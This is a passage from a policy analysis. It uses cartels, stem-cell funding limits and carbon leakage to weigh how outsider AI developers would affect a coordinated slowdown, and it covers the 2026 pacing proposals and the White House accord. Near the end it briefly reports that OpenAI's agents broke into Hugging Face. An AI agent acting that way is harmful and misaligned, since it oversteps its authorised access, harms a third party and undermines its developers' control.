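The outsiders remained after the restraint ended. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that their companies had already paid for the wells and platforms, which cost very little to keep running. Output outside OPEC fell every year from 1988 to 1993, but only after prices had been low for some time. Kemp found that OPEC raised its output from 18.5 million barrels a day in 1986 to 29.5 million in 1997, while real prices ended the period about where they had started. Similarly, an AI developer that built data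 centres and hired researchers while others slowed down would still have them when the slowdown ended.

### Shale

American companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. US crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to nearly 9 million in 2014, while oil mostly sold for more than $100 a barrel. The price started to fall in mid-2014. OPEC met that November and refused to cut production, expecting low prices to drive out producers with higher costs. By January 2016 a barrel cost less than $30.

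The plan worked only briefly. After the price had dropped by 70 percent, US output fell by only about a tenth, from about 9.6 million barrels a day in April 2015 to about 8.6 million in September 2016. Output passed its old peak in late 2017 and averaged more than 12 million barrels a day in 2019.

Shale oil production responds to prices faster than North Sea production. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that output from existing shale wells drops sharply once investment stops, whereas conventional fields keep producing for years. But a company can drill a new shale well within months, so production recovers soon after prices do. Baffes and Streifel pointed out that shale producers can also sell future output at a fixed price, which protects them from temporary price falls. Before OPEC had reached a deal with other producers, they warned that any agreement that raised prices would probably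 attract more investment and more oil from producers outside it.

In late 2016, OPEC joined Russia, Kazakhstan, Mexico and several other countries in a larger group, OPEC+, which agreed to cut output by about 1.8 million barrels a day. The new partners were to contribute nearly 0.6 million of that. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the group formed largely in response to the fall in prices that shale oil had caused. US output rose by more than 3 million barrels a day between 2016 and 2019, well above the whole group's cut, though some of that growth would have happened without the deal.

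OPEC could bring in Russia because the Russian government can influence how much its companies produce. OPEC had no such partner in the United States, where thousands of private companies make their own drilling decisions and antitrust law forbids them to agree on output. The largest source of new oil therefore stayed outside the cartel. The National's *UAE exit leaves Opec facing more rivals with limited buffers* (2026) reported that the United States accounted for 90 percent of the growth in world oil supply between 2015 and 2024.

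OPEC+ countries' share of world crude production fell from about 53 percent in 2016 to 46 percent in 2025. This decline somewhat overstates the outsiders' gains, since a group that cuts output loses share even if no one else produces more. For example, if a group producing 53 of every 100 barrels cut 5, its share would fall to about 51 percent with other producers' output unchanged.

### A member becomes an outsider

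The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. According to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026), OPEC produced 35 percent of the world's crude in 2025 and would have produced 31 percent without the UAE. OPEC+ produced 46 percent and would have produced about 42 percent without the UAE.

The UAE had spent heavily on capacity that its quota did not let it use. Enerdata (2026) put the investment programme at $150 billion and reported a long dispute with Saudi Arabia over the quota. In 2025 the UAE could have produced 4.2 million barrels a day but averaged 3.4 million, leaving about a fifth of its capacity idle. According to the Middle East Institute, no other OPEC+ member had to keep such a large share unused.

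Expectations about future demand also mattered. The consultancy Rystad Energy argued in a note, quoted in Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026), that as demand nears its peak, producers with spare capacity may put market share ahead of collective restraint. A country that expects to sell less oil later gains little by leaving it in the ground now. Angola had left OPEC in 2024 after its own dispute over production, and Qatar and Ecuador had left earlier.

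By September the UAE was producing 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than the quota that would have applied to it in May, according to a Reuters report in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimated 4.4 million. The UAE's state oil company disputed the data but didn't offer its own. One analyst attributed the higher output to the UAE's departure from OPEC, while another attributed it to the country's willingness to take risks to restart exports during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

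The war makes 2026 a poor year for judging what OPEC+ can do. Almost all of the group's remaining Gulf members have produced less than their quotas because of disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so the quotas have had little effect. The high oil price, about $91 a barrel in late November, is due more to the war than to restraint. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reported that seven leading members had announced no targets for 2027. Iraq was negotiating for a higher limit.

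### The vitamin C cartel

Most vitamin C goes into food and medicines. The Swiss company Roche had a monopoly until the 1970s, when Takeda of Japan and two German companies, Merck and BASF, entered the market. In 1990 Roche had 40 percent of world sales, Takeda 23 percent, and Merck and BASF about 14 percent between them. Other producers already had nearly a quarter.

The four companies began fixing prices in early 1991. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003) describes how they did it in unusual detail, because several of them handed over their meeting notes. To set quotas, they estimated total demand, subtracted what they expected Chinese and East European producers to sell, and divided the remainder, which they called the "available market". The textbook model of a cartel with a competitive fringe uses the same subtraction. Roche took 52 percent of the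 available market, Takeda 30, Merck 10 and BASF 8, in line with their sales in 1990.

The scheme worked at first, and the European price rose from 11.50 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) a kilogram in 1990 to about 15 in 1993–94. But Chinese manufacturers had invested heavily in new factories, and around 1993 their exports began to disrupt the cartel.

The four companies responded by trying to charge even more and cutting output. In early 1993 Roche proposed raising the target price from 25 German marks a kilogram in the second quarter to 27 in the fourth. The higher price would have made exporting more profitable for the Chinese producers just as their new factories were coming into use. The four also agreed to cut their quotas by 2.5 percent for the Europeans and 2.2 percent for Takeda.

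They then argued over who should make the next cut. The European companies wanted everyone to cut 5 percent, and by BASF's account they threatened to leave unless Takeda agreed. In November 1993 Takeda replied that Merck and BASF should cut more, since Chinese competition hurt them most directly. Roche warned that those two companies would then abandon the scheme and bring "chaos" to the market with low prices.

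In February 1994 Takeda suggested that the four cartel members take Chinese vitamin C off the market by buying it themselves, each in proportion to its market share. The plan failed because it would have affected the 1990 shares, which Roche insisted could not change. Even if adopted, it might not have worked for long, since a guaranteed buyer would have given the Chinese producers a reason to build more factories.

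BASF told the European Commission that the price had fallen by about a third by 1995. But according to Takeda's notes from August 1995, all four companies confirmed a minimum price of about 24 marks. The notes also show that the companies had lowered their forecast of the available market in Europe from 11,078 tonnes to 9,500, because demand had dropped and Chinese imports had risen rapidly.

Chinese competition was the main pressure on the cartel, though there were others. Roche accused Takeda of misreporting its sales. American investigators looking into price fixing in citric acid had asked Roche's US subsidiary for documents, and the four companies agreed on "complete security" and suspended direct contact with the subsidiary. The August meeting is the last on record. The European Commission dated the cartel's end to the end of 1995, but found no document showing exactly when it stopped.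 By 1998 the price of vitamin C had more than halved.

### Other vitamins, with and without Chinese competition

Roche also took part in cartels for other vitamins, which allows a comparison of similar schemes that faced different outsiders. The table shows European prices in ecus per kilogram.

| Vitamin | Price in 1990 | Later price under the cartel | Outsiders' share of the market | End of the cartel |
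|---|---|---|---|---|
| B6 | 25 | 46.50 (early 1993) | Chinese producers: 3% in 1989, about 48% in 1993 | mid-1994 |
| C | 11.50 | about 15 (1993–94) | all outsiders: about 23% in 1990, then rising | 1995 |
| E | 18.60 | 31.10 (1998) | Chinese producers: under 1% in 1989, 7% by the late 1990s | still running in 1998 |
| A | 38.80 | 54.50 (1998) | one Russian company: 7–9% | still running in 1998 |

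The vitamin E cartel raised the price by about two thirds and kept it there, because Chinese producers expanded only slowly. The price of vitamin B6 nearly doubled, and Chinese producers took 48 percent of the market within four years, according to Roche, which called that peak exceptional. A folic acid cartel collapsed in 1994 after what Takeda described as a vast quantity of Chinese material reached the market.

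The clearest difference between the cartels is how much supply outsiders could add. The size of the price rise doesn't explain the cartels' different outcomes, since the vitamin C cartel raised its price by less than the vitamin E cartel and ended sooner. Their methods don't explain the outcomes either, because all the cartels used much the same ones.

The B6 case also shows that outsiders can lose market share they have gained. The Chinese share had fallen back to 16 percent by 1997, after Roche cut its price by 28 percent to match theirs. Roche and its partners believed the Chinese companies had been selling below cost, which would explain why they could not keep all of their gains.

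The fines for all the vitamin cartels totaled €855 million, a record at the time, and The Irish Times reported that Roche's share was €462 million.

### The Chinese producers' own cartel

Chinese vitamin C producers kept growing, and by 2001 they had about 60 percent of the world market, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. American buyers sued several of them in 2005, alleging that since late 2001 they had agreed to fix prices and limit exports. The companies and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required them to do so.

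The trial court did not accept the ministry's account as final, and in 2013 a jury found for the buyers, which led to a judgment of about $147 million. The appeals court reversed it in 2016, reasoning that American courts had to defer to a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), ruling unanimously that such a statement deserves respectful consideration but does not bind the court. The appeals court then examined the Chinese rules itself, concluded that they had required the companies to fix prices, and in 2021 ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

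Producers that had undercut one cartel thus formed another within about six years. Limiting their sales had made little sense while Roche and its partners had most of the market, but it could be profitable once they had most of it themselves. The Chinese state was also able to organise them, which their foreign rivals had not done. An AI developer that stays out of an agreement while it is behind might likewise change its mind once it leads, but it would have to care about the danger, since slowing down would not bring it a higher price.

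### What usually ends cartels

The economists Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed research on cartels in many industries and concluded that cheating or poor monitoring only occasionally breaks them up. Cartels have more trouble with new competitors and with adjusting their agreement when economic conditions change. According to the survey, price wars often begin in disputes over that adjustment. Cartels last five to seven years on average, with wide variation, so the vitamin C cartel's lifespan was close to typical.

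The survey lists entry and bargaining as separate problems, but in vitamin C, entry led to the bargaining problem. Chinese exports reduced the sales available to the four companies, which could not agree on how to share the loss. In OPEC, too, members complied least when outsiders had taken the most sales and quotas had become more painful. A count of cartels that ended through bargaining failure would probably include some that outsiders had already weakened.

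*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein 2011) analysed the lifespans of international cartels statistically. Cartels with a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for dealing with changes in demand, were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. The vitamin C cartel corrected for quarterly deviations from quota, but it had no accepted way to change the quotas themselves. OPEC is an exception to the finding on retaliation. Saudi Arabia raised output in 1985–86 partly to punish members that had exceeded their quotas, and OPEC survived.

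These statistics come from cartels that left enough evidence to study. In related work, Suslow and Levenstein studied 72 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A cartel that outsiders defeated in its first few months might never attract an investigator, and companies that expect such a defeat may not form a cartel at all. Such samples therefore probably understate how often outsiders prevent collusion.

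Agreements between governments have a similar record. *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements*, a World Bank study by Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, reviews nearly a century of pacts to manage the prices of commodities other than oil. Those made after the Second World War covered about 65 percent of world production on average, and many included importing countries as well as exporters. When the pacts raised prices, producers outside them expanded, members exceeded their quotas and customers found substitutes. All of the pacts eventually failed or disbanded, whereas OPEC has lasted more than sixty years.

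### Speed, cost and admission

How long restraint lasted depended first on how quickly outsiders could add production. North Sea oil took most of a decade to become a significant source of supply, and OPEC earned enormous revenues in the meantime. Chinese vitamin C began to hurt the cartel about two years after the cartel first raised prices. Shale companies could respond to a higher price within months, so OPEC+ has had to limit its output while a large competitor could quickly expand.

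An agreement that requires restraint for only a fixed period could succeed where a cartel would fail. OPEC wanted to keep prices high indefinitely, so outsiders defeated that aim even though they arrived late. If AI developers need two years for safety research, and outsiders need three years to build the data centres and skills to catch up, the developers can finish the research first.

The outsiders' costs determined whether they depended on the cartel. Much of the new oil of the 1970s and 1980s was expensive to produce, so it was worth producing only at a high price. Chinese vitamin C was cheap to produce, and its makers took most of the world market after the cartel had ended, when the price was lower than before the cartel began. They would probably have overtaken Roche eventually without price fixing, and the cartel's high prices only helped them do it sooner. AI incumbents could also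 lose some ground during a slowdown that they would have lost anyway.

A cartel can admit outsiders only if someone can commit them to the agreement and existing members will make room. OPEC had both when it brought in Russia. The records of the vitamin C cartel show no attempt to recruit the Chinese producers, though members discussed buying their output. Roche would not reopen the 1990 shares even for its existing partners. The UAE was already an OPEC member, but it left after its capacity had outgrown its quota. In both cartels, shares based on past sales or negotiated quotas stopped matching what the fastest-growing producers could make. An AI agreement that preserved today's ranking would have the same problem with any developer that expected to rise, which is why Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse one.

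## Stem-cell research and carbon limits: how much activity moved elsewhere

OPEC and the vitamin makers held back output to raise their prices. Governments sometimes limit an activity because they think it does harm, which is closer to AI developers' reason for restraint. Researchers have estimated how much activity moved elsewhere in two such cases: American limits on human embryonic stem-cell research and limits on carbon emissions.

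### The 2001 limit on stem-cell funding

James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, so they have great medical promise, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

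The policy therefore restricted one source of money but left the research legal. It was still a serious obstacle. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, and scientists who used federal grants to study approved lines and private money to study new ones had to run two separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other things.

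Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them each year, separating American authors from the rest. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998 and both caused similar excitement, but no comparable policy affected RNA interference. If the American share of follow-up work fell further in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

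By this measure, American output after 2001 was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was about 51 percent in 2001, 60 percent in 2003 and 33 percent in 2004. By 2007 it was 21 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Uncertainty probably contributed more to the 2001 shortfall than the policy did, since papers take six months to a year to appear and the new administration had put grant applications on hold before it decided. The yearly figures are also imprecise because they rest on only 16 early papers. The estimated gap was already more than a third in 1999, two years before the policy.

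Scientists with other resources recovered first. Output at the 25 leading American universities returned almost to normal within a few years, while other institutions were still behind in 2007. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, and papers by Americans alone fell furthest behind.

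State money arrived too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to fund projects, did so only in December 2005. But state funding seems to have mattered later. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that states that began funding in 2005–06 pulled away from the others from about 2007. California and Massachusetts eventually accounted for 42 percent of American publications. Much of the work that federal policy discouraged thus moved to other funders inside the United States.

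Vakili and colleagues found no significant loss for the country as a whole. American researchers contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that they identified from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share in stem-cell research rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–08, while the share in RNA interference fell from 47 to 34 percent.

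These results conflict less than they seem to, because a loss lasting about three years, followed by a recovery, fits all three studies reasonably well. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so a bad start barely affects the decade's total, and Moon and Cho's 22 percent is a share of very few papers.

### Whether the work went abroad

Stem-cell research outside the United States grew quickly after 2001, but it might have done so without the American limit. Furman and colleagues could not isolate the limit's effect on any other country. They estimated that stem-cell research worldwide ran about 8 percent above the trend in RNA interference research from 2002 to 2007, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of more than 40 percent to a doubling. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012) found that publications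 had grown worldwide over the previous five years whether or not national policy was strict, which suggests that much of the foreign growth would have happened anyway.

The shares that Vakili and colleagues calculated for groups of countries support the same conclusion. Their restrictive group, whose members typically made the research illegal, includes Germany, Japan and France. The permissive group includes Britain, China, Israel and Singapore.

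| Where authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Permissive countries' share was 17 percentage points higher in embryonic stem cells than in RNA interference. Restrictive countries' share was 14 points lower, and the American share was the same in both fields. Permissive countries therefore seem to have gained share mostly from countries that banned the work, not from the United States, which only declined to fund part of it. Some of the gain reflects an early start, since Israeli scientists had written several of the field's founding papers.

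The evidence of displacement is better for the creation of new cell lines, the one kind of work that the American policy singled out. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho's finding that the American share of this work declined after 2001. In 2002–05, the permissive countries' share of it was 17.8 percent higher than their share of the whole field. Several people whom Dominique McMahon interviewed in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had made the field a strategic one to enter.

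American scientists took part in some of the work that moved abroad. Almost 30 percent of their papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, and they worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the comparison fields.

### How carbon emissions leak

Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a country's emissions cut achieves less if it causes emissions to rise elsewhere. Economists call this rise carbon leakage and, as with oil, measure it as a share of the cut.

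Leakage happens in two main ways. First, a carbon price makes steel, cement and aluminium more expensive to produce, so customers buy from factories in countries without such a price, and companies build their next plants there. Second, when one region burns less coal, oil and gas, these fuels become cheaper on the world market, and other regions burn more of them even if no factory moves.

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Most were between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. The highest was 41 percent, far below the 100 percent at which a climate policy would only relocate emissions.

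The estimates depend heavily on how economists build their models. Models of the whole economy, which include the effect on fuel prices, give leakage estimates about 6 percentage points higher than models of single industries, most of which leave that effect out. Leakage is also higher in models where buyers switch readily between domestic and foreign goods. Even after Branger and Quirion allowed for such differences and dropped the most unusual results, about half of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

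A larger coalition has less leakage because production has fewer places to go. Branger and Quirion's statistical summary of the models predicts leakage of 17 percent if Europe cuts its emissions by a fifth on its own, 12 percent for the industrialised countries without Russia, and 10 percent if China joins them. The margins of error are wide, and the estimate for Europe ranges from 7 to 27 percent.

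By contrast, statistical studies of what happened after governments introduced carbon prices had found no evidence of leakage as of 2013, according to Branger and Quirion.

One reason for the difference is that governments had protected the industries most likely to move. The EU gave heavy industry many of its emission permits for free, to protect it from competitors in countries with lower carbon costs. Permits were also cheap, at less than €10 a tonne in 2013. The models, by contrast, typically assumed a 20 percent cut in emissions, and their scenarios without a border charge show what would happen if industry had no protection.

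The statistical studies would also have missed part of any leakage. They can compare a regulated industry with an unregulated one, but a fall in the world price of fuel affects every country at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Relocation also takes time. A company with a working steel mill will usually keep running it and build only the next one abroad, perhaps ten or twenty years later. The early studies therefore show that modest carbon prices with generous exemptions did not drive industry out within a few years. They provide little evidence about what a high price without exemptions would do.

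### The EU's border charge

The EU now intends to replace the free permits with a charge on importers, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). Importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have to buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods. A foreign steelmaker that sells in Europe then faces the same carbon cost as a European one, even if its own government has not agreed to any carbon limits.

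After a trial period in which importers only reported emissions, the charge took full effect on 1 January 2026, according to S&P Global. Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide and costs the average auction price of an EU emission permit. The first official price was €75.36, according to EY's *The CBAM certificate price for the first quarter of 2026*. Importers will not pay until February 2027, when they start buying certificates for goods imported in 2026, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026).

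From the beginning, importers have had to pay the EU's carbon border charge on the emissions from making a sheet of steel, but not when the same steel arrives in a finished product, so a manufacturer can avoid the charge by doing the next stage of work abroad. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to close part of this gap by extending the charge to another 417 products from January 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", and both institutions still have to adopt it formally.

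*EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (EUbusiness, 2026) put the annual value of covered imports at €111 billion under the original rules and €265 billion under the new ones. A product qualifies only if carbon costs make up at least 5 percent of its total cost and imports make up at least 10 percent of its EU market.

It is too early to measure the effect on emissions. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, leakage averages 14 percent without a border charge and 6 percent with one. When they held the models' other assumptions constant, the charge lowered leakage by about 6 percentage points. In some models, emissions outside the coalition fall too. Covering every sector, not only heavy industry, makes the most difference. But a border charge does nothing about cheaper fuel, so some leakage remains in most models of the whole economy.

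The charge also depends on knowing how much carbon foreign factories emit. Campolmi, Fadinger, Forlati and colleagues (2025) argue that this is so hard to observe that such charges can cover only a limited range of products. They propose tariffs that would offset leakage without that information.

Outsiders resent paying for a policy they did not choose. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU acted alone, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and the dispute resumed at the November 2025 climate summit in Brazil. The chapter adds that producers able to invest in low-carbon goods could gain an advantage in the European market. Branger and Quirion noted that a border charge might persuade outsiders to join the coalition or might start a trade war.

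### What carries over to AI

Ideas spread easily in AI research, as they do in stem-cell research. By 2001 scientists had already published the main stem-cell discoveries, and laboratories in Israel, Australia and Britain had the skills to build on them. American scientists who wanted to continue needed only a donor to fund them or a foreign partner. Similarly, AI developers cannot withdraw the methods they have published, and a researcher whose employer slows down can take what they know to a new company.

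Replacing funding is much harder in AI than in stem-cell research. Furman and colleagues cautioned that private money may be able to replace public money only in relatively small fields. The American government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005, and Harvard's donors alone could give more than that. Very few outsiders could match the hundreds of billions of dollars that leading AI developers have committed to compute.

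Large computing sites are more like steelworks than laboratories, because they need land, power and years of construction. Unlike a steelworks, a finished site can serve researchers on another continent. If incumbents slowed down, some work could move within weeks to suitable rented computing capacity, but further growth would have to wait for new sites. Early leakage would therefore depend mainly on how much spare capacity there was and who was willing to rent it out.

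Governments could copy the border charge by letting developers sell AI services in their markets only if they kept to the incumbents' limits. This would put pressure on outsiders that need American or European customers, but not on a state project without such customers. It would not stop outsiders from buying chips that the incumbents no longer wanted, just as the border charge does not stop other countries from burning cheaper fuel. A secret training run would probably be even harder to detect than a foreign steel mill's emissions.

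The low estimates of carbon leakage are also less reassuring when applied to AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a climate policy with 14 percent leakage keeps 86 percent of its benefit. If the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable model, who receives the leaked compute matters more than the percentage. If outsiders took up 14 percent of the compute that incumbents withdrew, it might change very little when spread over fifty small developers, but a single strong developer could use it to take the lead.

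The stem-cell case is more encouraging about timing. The American shortfall was deepest in the first three years, before scientists had found other funding and set up separate laboratories. A delay that long would cover the extra year or two Amodei wants, provided outsiders were also slow to fill the gap. The stem-cell studies cannot show whether foreign laboratories were slow to make up for the American shortfall.

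## The 2026 pacing proposals and the White House accord

Between June and December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Some companies also delayed models on their own. None of the companies' public agreements limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

In June, Anthropic suggested that the top companies work out a coordinated way to pause development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) quoted the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Later proposals were more specific about how to slow down.

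### The employees' statement

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories said they were turning to a government because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

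The statement was not binding and set no limit on the speed of development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. This made it easier to sign, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without wanting one now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to pace progress "at some point in the future".

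In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduced, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz called SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, the only conspicuous absence. Two days after publication, however, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI among the signatories' employers.

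Some signatories worked for likely outsiders. Le360 also listed employees of Mistral, a French developer, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American newcomer. Willison (2026) noted that the list later grew to 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, another newcomer. Concern about the danger therefore extends beyond the incumbents. However, an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer, and none of the employers Le360 named was Chinese.

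### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay. He said developers must slow down now and proposed three steps, each of which would bind a larger group than the one before.

In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other companies, and asked governments to require it of the others. He regarded it as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

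In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the second and third steps concern speed directly. Anthropic could not take either by itself, so only the commitment to inspection took effect in September. Inspection can slow a company if evaluators find problems that it has to fix, but does not otherwise limit how fast the company works.

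Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the essay the same day. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quoted Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", while Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Neither quoted reply contained a limit, a date or a promise to adopt the first step. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call more cautiously and that the White House pushed back.

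Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is plausible for commercial advantage among companies that all slow down together. The national lead seems less likely to survive if foreign developers continue at full speed, so the claim depends on the third step succeeding or on slowing foreign developers some other way.

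### The White House accord

President Donald Trump invited the heads of leading technology companies to the White House on 29 September. They signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

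According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduced much of the text, each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
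- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees repairs

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord does not limit speed, training compute or model releases. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei's second step would make the rate of progress a shared decision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) pointed out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices.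 Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

The participants disagreed about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg, quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), also called it a start and thought the whole industry could accept it. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, since the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

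Many serious developers did not sign, including Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, although people from all five had signed the employees' statement. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other Chinese labs did not join either.

For now, it matters less that some developers haven't signed than it would under an agreement to restrain development. Audits cost little compared with training, so a developer gains no great advantage by avoiding them, and the signatories aren't slowing down in a way that would let outsiders catch up. The absences would matter more if the signatories later agreed to limit their pace of development. They would already have auditors to check one another, but would know much less about what the non-signatories were doing.

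Nvidia is an unusual signatory because outsiders need its chips. The accord covers how companies control their own models, so Nvidia can still sell to any customer the law allows. A promise about chip sales would have affected outsiders far more than a promise about audits.

### A proposal for a speed limit

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed an American law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, and the government could block a model's release or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

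The proposed speed limit is a waiting period meant to slow the cycle in which AI models help build their successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models. It could still use its older models for research, and the rule would not in itself stop it from selling the new model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how much the waiting period would delay automation. The forecasting group assumed, generously, that the period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median result, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland warned that both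 figures are highly uncertain.

Even the longer delay is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, so the fifth element would have to provide the rest. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. People disagree about whether a given model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the present science of risk assessment cannot settle such disputes.

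The choice also affects outsiders. A research cap would let a company keep its chips and use them to serve customers. If regulators instead stopped it from deploying a new model, it might lose customers to outside developers that could offer something better.

A law would bind more developers than the accord does. Frontier companies within American jurisdiction would have to comply whether or not they had signed the accord, so Thinking Machines Lab could no longer gain an advantage by staying out. Foreign developers working abroad would remain outsiders unless the law also set conditions for selling in the United States.

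Anthropic alone is trying a weaker version of the waiting period until Congress acts. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project expects that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

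### What developers have delayed

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote around the same time that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) recorded that two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

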